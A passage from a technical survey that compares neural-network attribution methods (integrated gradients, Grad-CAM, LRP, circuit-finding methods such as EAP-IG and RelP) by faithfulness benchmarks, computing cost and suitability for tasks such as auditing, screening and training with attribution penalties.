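| Gradient | 0.187 / 0.086 | 0.257 / 0.163 | 0.173 / 0.093 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.320 / 0.055 | 0.404 / 0.143 | 0.298 / 0.068 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 / 0.056 | 0.257 / 0.163 | 0.173 / 0.093 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 / 0.165 | 0.525 / 0.138 | 0.384 / 0.248 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion area of all eleven methods and the worst deletion area. Inserting pixels in the order given by its smooth map quickly reveals a whole object, which restores the network's confidence. Deletion is more effective when it removes a few decisive pixels scattered over the image, and these can't be identified from a smooth map. Insertion minus deletion is 0.465 for Grad-CAM and 0.265 for integrated gradients on ResNet-50, but 0.136 and 0.230 on CLIP, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the network.

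Guided backpropagation has exactly the same areas as the plain gradient on both transformers, probably because the software changes only the ReLUs and these networks have none. If so, the modified rule never ran, and the matching areas don't show that guided backpropagation is as faithful as the gradient.

The benchmark also combines six measures into an average rank, but the average ranks differ between the main paper and the supplement. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the main paper ranks Grad-CAM first with an average of 2.67 and gives guided backpropagation 4.50. In the supplement, guided backpropagation is first with 3.83 and Grad-CAM has 4.50. Two of the six measures also have identical values throughout the ImageNet results, although one is meant to track the network's confidence and the other its accuracy. Counting the duplicated values only once would change Grad-CAM's average in the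 supplement from 4.50 to 5.20.

Infidelity, one of the six measures, should in principle reward scores of the right size, because it checks them against the effects of small random changes e to the input:

infidelity = average of (e · scores − (F(x) − F(x − e)))²

But Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before computing the measures. On the example network, this turns the gradient (1, −1), gradient × input (3, −1) and integrated gradients (1.5, −0.5) into (1, 0), which is also the guided backpropagation map. The rescaling removes the sign and size of the scores, so the measure can no longer favor methods that satisfy completeness. On ResNet-50, the methods' infidelity ranged only from 0.075 to 0.090, with standard deviations of about 0.18 across images.

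The rankings changed again on medical images. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the worst average rank of all eleven methods for CT scans, while the plain gradient tied for first. For skin images, guided backpropagation came first. No method led on all networks and types of image, and Kowsar and colleagues advise testing a method on the network and images it will be used for before choosing it.

### Optimizing the score itself

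If a high score proved that a heatmap was faithful, the best approach would be to maximize the score directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with a method called Ra-NEM. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to rank the pixels:

1. The second network gives every pixel of a training image a score.
2. The program picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. A little random noise in the ranking makes training possible.
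3. The classifier processes the altered image.
4. Training adjusts the second network so that the classifier's probability for its original prediction rises.

Averaged over all values of k, that probability is the area under the insertion curve. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the second network hadn't seen in training, the insertion area minus the deletion area was:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG-16 | ViT |
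|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |

Ra-NEM performs best on three of the four networks. Versions trained with only noise, only zeros or only blurring still scored between 0.450 and 0.465 on ConvNeXt, so it isn't simply fitted to one way of removing pixels. Its lead also shows that the pixel order integrated gradients produces is well short of the best possible one.

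Integrated gradients can score poorly on a removal test without any error in the method, even if the integral is computed exactly. Its path from a black baseline dims all the pixels together, whereas the test deletes some completely and leaves the others at full strength. The test therefore uses images that aren't on the path.

A high score shows that the top-ranked pixels are enough to preserve the prediction on images altered in this way, but the network may not have relied on those pixels in the original photograph. Training could also find pixels that work mainly because of how the network reacts to altered images. Ra-NEM's values also don't give the size or sign of a pixel's contribution. Møller and colleagues state that only the order of the values has meaning.

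Some predictions have no single best ranking of features. Take F = 0.6·a + b·c, with all three features at 1 and a baseline of zero. The best single feature to keep is a, with an output of 0.6, but the best pair is b and c, with an output of 1. No ranking can start with a and also have b and c as its top two. A single best ranking requires what Møller and colleagues call monotonicity, which means that the best set of n features is contained in the best set of n + 1. They concede that this is unrealistic for many models. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) respond by searching directly for the best set of a fixed size. Their search tries many masks and keeps those with the highest output, so it too optimizes a quantity close to what the insertion test measures.

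Møller and colleagues also tested how much the choice of replacement for missing pixels matters. On ConvNeXt, they compared noise, zeros and blurring, using the same replacement for both the insertion and deletion curves. Ra-NEM's score ranged from 0.261 to 0.466, but the order of Ra-NEM, RISE and integrated gradients stayed the same, and they describe the ranking as stable. RISE beat integrated gradients in all three comparisons, for instance by 0.267 to 0.191 with zeros. In their main table, however, they blurred the missing pixels for insertion and set them to zero for deletion, and integrated gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253.

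### Which findings recur

Whether integrated gradients improves on the plain gradient is the easiest result to compare across studies. For Møller and colleagues and for Kowsar and colleagues, the numbers are insertion minus deletion, and higher is better. For *Playing the network backward*, they are average logits during pixel removal, and lower is better:

| Network and study | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
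|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Møller and colleagues | 0.396 | 0.397 |
| ResNet-50, Kowsar and colleagues | 0.101 | 0.265 |
| ResNet-50, *Playing the network backward* | 5.91 | 5.82 |
| Vision transformer, Møller and colleagues | 0.325 | 0.456 |
| Vision transformer, Kowsar and colleagues | 0.094 | 0.261 |
| Vision transformer, *Playing the network backward* | 8.08 | 7.93 |
| VGG-16, Møller and colleagues | 0.296 | 0.313 |
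| VGG-16, *Playing the network backward* | 10.96 | 11.89 |

Integrated gradients is ahead in seven of the eight rows, by margins that range from negligible to large. The ResNet-50 results come from different versions of the network, because Kowsar and colleagues used the first set of weights that the torchvision software library offers for it and *Playing the network backward* used the second. The treatment of signs may also matter, because *Playing the network backward* discards the sign of the gradient and Kowsar and colleagues don't mention doing so.

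LRP's advantage over integrated gradients in removal tests has more consistent support. It appears on all three networks in *Playing the network backward* and in Anani and colleagues' deletion test on ResNet-18, and the early CLEVR-XAI result points the same way. Some of this evidence comes from institutes where LRP was developed, but Anani and colleagues work elsewhere. The finding covers only mixed rules and settings chosen for the purpose. In a ReLU network, the ε rule with a negligible ε is the same as gradient × input, so it can't do better than that method.

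Grad-CAM repeatedly does well on tests that use large regions, such as insertion, patch removal and grids at the last layer, and badly on tests that depend on individual pixels. This is because its map is coarse, so the pattern should hold for other convolutional networks, though the CT results show that good performance isn't certain even on region-based tests.

The results for guided backpropagation are inconsistent. It has the best average rank on ResNet-50 in Kowsar and colleagues' supplement, but it is the worst backpropagation method at the input pixels in Anani and colleagues' grids. On transformers, its areas under the insertion and deletion curves are the same as the plain gradient's. Because it also gives x2 a score of zero at every input in the example network, a good rank in one of these tables is weak evidence that it is faithful.

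## What each method costs and which jobs it suits

Removal tests compare the quality of heatmaps but don't measure how long they take to compute. Integrated gradients can need hundreds of gradients for one image, while LRP needs one backward pass. The time spent adapting the code to a new network can matter even more than the computing time.

### Passes, memory and code

The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation for Captum, a PyTorch attribution library, lists the passes, memory and limits of most of these methods. The table below adds LRP and the changes to the code. In the table, m is the number of steps in integrated gradients.

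| Method | Passes per input | Memory | Code needed | Works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Activations for one input | None beyond the gradient | Any differentiable network |
| Integrated gradients | m forward, m backward | Activations for every step in the batch | A loop and a baseline | Any differentiable network |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | Activations for one input | A new rule at each ReLU | Networks with ReLUs |
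| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Activations from the chosen layer up | Access to that layer | Networks with a spatial feature map |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 guided backward, part of 1 ordinary backward | Both maps | Both of the above | Convolutional networks with ReLUs |
| LRP | 1 forward, about 1 backward | Activations and relevance | A rule for every layer type | Networks whose layers all have rules |
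| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | Activations for input and baseline | A rule at each nonlinearity, and a baseline | Networks whose nonlinearities all have rules |

Guided Grad-CAM can reuse one forward pass, but it needs two backward passes because the guided rule would change the derivatives that Grad-CAM averages. Grad-CAM's backward pass is short, and in VGG-16 it covers only the fully connected layers and the last pooling layer. *FAME* (2026) reports that its method for explaining image classifiers and face recognition was slower than Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM's backward pass goes only as far as the activation map.

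Integrated gradients needs the least engineering because it doesn't require changes to the network. LRP needs the most, because its user has to find rules for each normalisation layer, activation function and gate, and then choose among them. Krebs and colleagues, for example, replaced the γ rule in Captum's LRP with the αβ rule to get sharper maps. Captum's DeepLIFT supports only a small set of nonlinearities, so a network with an unusual one needs extra code.

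Grad-CAM is easy to add to a convolutional network, but a transformer has no convolutional feature map. Eshghi and colleagues explain that patch tokens, class tokens or attention matrices can take its place. The user has to decide which of these to use, and the choice changes what the heatmap means.

### A budget for 10,000 images

Suppose one forward and one backward pass together take 20 milliseconds. Explaining 10,000 images with a one-pass method then takes 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 seconds. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50 times as long, 10,000 seconds or about 2.8 hours. With 300 steps it takes 16.7 hours, and a second baseline doubles either figure. Grad-CAM takes less than 200 seconds, and guided Grad-CAM less than 400.

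Batching can shorten the wait for a single explanation. A graphics processor (GPU) can process the 50 images on a straight path together, but it must hold 50 sets of activations until the backward pass. If one set takes 100 MB, all 50 take 5 GB. Processing ten images at a time needs only 1 GB but takes five rounds.

Batching narrows the speed gap much less for a large collection. A one-pass method can process 50 photographs in the memory that integrated gradients uses for one, so integrated gradients is again about 50 times slower once the GPU is fully occupied.

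### Measured times

Recent timings come from different networks and GPUs. *Extremal Contours* (2025) timed methods on ten images, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) on 30 brain scans, and Krebs and colleagues on 1,499 tiles of a tissue slide. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the time per step on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in batches of 64.

| GPU and network | Method | Time |
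|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.020 s |
| RTX 3090 | Integrated gradients | 0.099 s |
| A40, VGG-16 | Grad-CAM++ or HiResCAM | 0.08 s |
| A40, VGG-16 | LRP, mixed rules | 0.11 s |
| A40, VGG-16 | Occlusion | 1.06 s |
| T4, EfficientNet-B1 | Grad-CAM | 0.92 s |
| T4, EfficientNet-B1 | Score-CAM, one forward pass per channel | 7.50 s |
| A100, ResNet101 | Integrated gradients, one step | 0.0016 s |

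Only rows with the same GPU and network are comparable. The times for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ differ by a factor of 46 between the T4 and the RTX 3090, but differences between the methods explain little of that gap, since Grad-CAM++ took only 1% longer than Grad-CAM on the T4.

At the A100's speed, 50 steps for each of 10,000 images take about 13 minutes instead of 2.8 hours. A faster GPU can make integrated gradients practical, though a single gradient per image would take only 16 seconds.

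Memory can also determine which method to use. On the A40, HiResCAM used 1.6 GB, LRP 2.5 GB and occlusion 36 GB. LRP used more than HiResCAM because it continues down to the pixels and has to store the activations along the way.

When Kim and colleagues processed one image at a time, the running time grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. Spectral IG took about 1.2 seconds at roughly 200 steps, while an adaptive path method that averaged 2,040 steps took about 12 seconds. On text, the time can grow more slowly than the number of steps. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), integrated gradients with 300 steps took 0.454 seconds per text and DeepLIFT took 0.046. Integrated gradients took only about ten times as long despite computing 300 times as many gradients, probably because short texts leave much of a processor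 idle unless they are batched.

### Attribution inside language models

Researchers also use attribution to find which internal parts of a language model produce a behaviour. These parts include attention heads, individual neurons and MLP blocks (the feed-forward layers between the attention layers). A circuit is a small set of these parts and their connections that accounts for the behaviour.

The direct method is activation patching, in which the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one. In the clean prompt, for example, Mary and John visit a store and John hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The corrupted prompt is changed so that "Mary" is no longer the answer. The experimenter then repeats the clean run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run, and measures how much the output changes. Each component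 needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 connections between components, so testing them all takes that many passes per prompt.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient. If a is a component's clean activation, a′ its corrupted activation and M the output being measured, the estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

with the derivative taken in the clean run. This is gradient × input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, and it needs two forward passes and one backward pass. It can also miss a component's effect because of saturation.

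Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's clean and corrupted outputs, zᵥ is v's input and L is the loss. The method computes the derivatives in m runs on blends of the two prompts' embeddings, so scoring all the connections takes m gradient computations in total.

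Relevance patching (RelP) instead keeps the single backward pass and changes its rules. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP:

- At a normalisation layer, the scaling factor counts as a constant.
- At a smooth activation function such as GELU, the gate counts as a constant.
- At a linear layer, the ordinary derivative applies.
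- Where two computed quantities multiply each other, each gets half, as in AttnLRP.

A further rule can treat attention weights as constants, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

The example network f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) shows how the estimates differ. Let the two inner ReLUs be the components, (3, 1) the clean input and (0, 0) the corrupted one:

| Method | Effect of replacing ReLU(x1) | Effect of replacing ReLU(x2) |
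|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | −3 | 1 |
| Average gradient, as in EAP-IG with many steps | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| RelP | −3 | 1 |

RelP gives the same result as attribution patching here because this network has only linear layers and ReLUs. RelP's rules change the result only in networks that have normalisation, smooth activations or gates, as language models do.

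The averaged gradient doesn't match activation patching either. Its scores sum to −1, the effect of replacing both components together, whereas activation patching replaces them one at a time. In a deep network, EAP-IG's scores may not even sum to the joint effect, because hidden activations don't necessarily change at a constant rate even when the embeddings do.

### Faithfulness and cost of EAP-IG and RelP

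Hanna and colleagues tested circuits by replacing every connection outside them with its value on a corrupted prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts. On GPT-2 small, EAP-IG with five steps equalled or beat edge attribution patching (EAP), its one-gradient counterpart, on all six tasks. The gap was largest on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. But on the task with Mary and John, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while activation patching soon passed 0.8.

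Three steps would have been enough for EAP-IG. A simpler method that averages only the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts did as well on every task except subject–verb agreement. So most of the benefit came from using a second gradient rather than from computing the integral accurately.

A later paper, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), found almost no difference between EAP and EAP-IG. It measures the area between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. On GPT-2 small, both methods scored 0.03 on the Mary-and-John task, and on subject–verb agreement EAP scored 0.06 and EAP-IG 0.05. Averaging over sizes may hide differences between the two methods on small circuits, where Hanna and colleagues found that EAP failed.

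For RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues computed the correlation with activation patching over 100 prompts of the Mary-and-John type. The first number in each cell is for attribution patching and the second for RelP. The residual stream is the running sum to which all components add their outputs.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
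| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP improves most on MLP outputs and the residual stream, and it needs no extra passes. Its correlations on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are much weaker.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared RelP with integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B. RelP found more faithful circuits in almost all settings, using one backward pass where integrated gradients used ten. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement. Arora and colleagues also report that RelP is the best attribution method on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding circuits. They developed RelP themselves, at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues but independently,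 so a comparison by others would be useful.

EAP-IG and RelP can both score well yet find different circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran both methods on five models and six tasks. The rank correlation between the two methods' component scores averaged only 0.36. For the same task, the two circuits shared 23% of their combined components, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Disabling another task's EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own (the average difference was 0.7 percentage points), so a component can score highly because every task needs it.

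### Correcting the one-gradient estimate

Attribution patching's errors can be large in bigger models too. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the average error for the five most important components as a share of the range of true effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 19.8% for the Mary-and-John task and 53.2% for recalling facts. A correction that uses second derivatives at five points along the change lowered the first error to 3.5% but the second only to 48.7%.

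They rejected integrated gradients at this scale because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. That figure is for integrating over each attention head separately, and doesn't apply to EAP-IG, which scores everything together. Integrating over one head alone is also an odd use of the method, because by completeness the result equals the change in output when that head's activation is replaced, and activation patching measures that change exactly with a single forward pass.

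In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small representative sample of neurons to measure their effects exactly. They add the median error of the sample's estimates to the estimates for the unmeasured neurons, then spend the remaining time patching the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17–26% lower than if they had spent the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. The calculation took 1.3 to 2.1 seconds per layer. On Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14–18%, at 3.5 to 6.5 seconds per layer.

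All these methods usually need pairs of matching prompts, which take time to write and affect the result. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the pairs by looking for directions that the gradients of paraphrased prompts share. Its circuits were about as good as, or better than, those of the EAP methods, but only on two small models.

RelP is a sensible choice for a first search through a language model's components if rules exist for all the model's layers. If they don't, EAP-IG with about five steps is a sensible alternative. In either case, the user should directly patch the top components and a random sample of the rest. Tests of the whole circuit should use more than one kind of replacement value, because the choice can reverse the ranking of methods, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026).

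### Auditing a numeric score

If an explanation has to account for an amount, such as an insurance premium, integrated gradients is the natural choice because of its completeness. Computing time is rarely a problem, since an audit usually covers few cases and tabular networks are small. The auditor has to check that the scores add up to the correct total and that each score holds when the number of steps doubles, then repeat the calculation with a second baseline. In a larger audit, DeepLIFT can replace integrated gradients if the two agree on a sample of cases.

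### Locating an object

Grad-CAM or HiResCAM is usually enough to show which region of an image a convolutional network responded to. Krebs and colleagues replaced occlusion with HiResCAM for a prostate cancer detector, which cut the time for 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours. In a removal test, the three CAM methods they tried did clearly better than occlusion and LRP.

The choice still involved a trade-off, because a pathologist who reviewed the maps found that HiResCAM falsely marked more regions and that plain CAM also showed tissue that counted against cancer. Before relying on a map, the user should check that covering the highlighted region lowers the class's logit more than covering other regions of the same size. If the image contains a second object, the map for that object should highlight a different place.

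### Screening many inputs

Someone checking which of 10,000 photographs a network classifies by their watermark can't wait hours for each version of the network. Gradient × input can rank the photographs in about 200 seconds, at 20 milliseconds each, and so can LRP if its rules are already in place. Integrated gradients with 50 steps can then examine the top 200 in another 200 seconds.

Saturation can hide a feature from a plain gradient, so it is necessary to check a random sample of the photographs that the first method passed over. Running integrated gradients on 200 of them brings the total time to ten minutes. If none shows the problem, there is 95% confidence that the screening missed it in less than 1.5% of the photographs it passed over. This assumes that integrated gradients would detect the watermark, which requires a baseline of a different colour from the watermark.

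### Attributing text

Integrated gradients costs more on text but also tends to do better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, and scored how much the output changed when high-scoring words lost information. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Time per review | Faithfulness score |
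|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.45 s | 0.745 |
| Attention weights | 0.31 s | 0.735 |
| Random scores | – | 0.707 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 s | 0.698 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 s | 0.694 |

Two of the methods that need little compute did worse than random scores, and integrated gradients was only slightly ahead of the attention weights. DeepLIFT and a version of expected gradients also had the worst results on all four datasets in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. The comparison above doesn't include AttnLRP, which is a good candidate when there are too many texts for integrated gradients. Users should test any method by comparing the effect of removing its highest-scoring words with the effect of removing the same number of random words.

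### Training with attribution penalties

A developer can also add a penalty to the training loss for attribution to features the network shouldn't use, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Training then has to differentiate the attribution with respect to the weights, which requires second derivatives. Zhang and Wang found that a similar calculation took 2.8 times as long as an ordinary backward pass. If the time per gradient rises from 20 milliseconds to 60, a penalty based on one gradient adds ten minutes to each pass through 10,000 images, and one based on 50 steps adds 8.3 hours.

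Expected gradients suits training with a penalty on attribution scores because one sample per image can be enough. Much of the noise averages out over many training steps, but a penalty on squared scores also penalises the noise, so it may need more than one sample. In a network without biases, a single gradient is enough to compute integrated gradients exactly from a baseline of zero.

The plain gradient is a risky basis for a penalty, because the network can lower the penalty by saturating while still using the mark. After training, the developer should therefore add the mark to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and check that the predictions stay the same. A low penalty can't replace this test, because training optimised the penalty directly.
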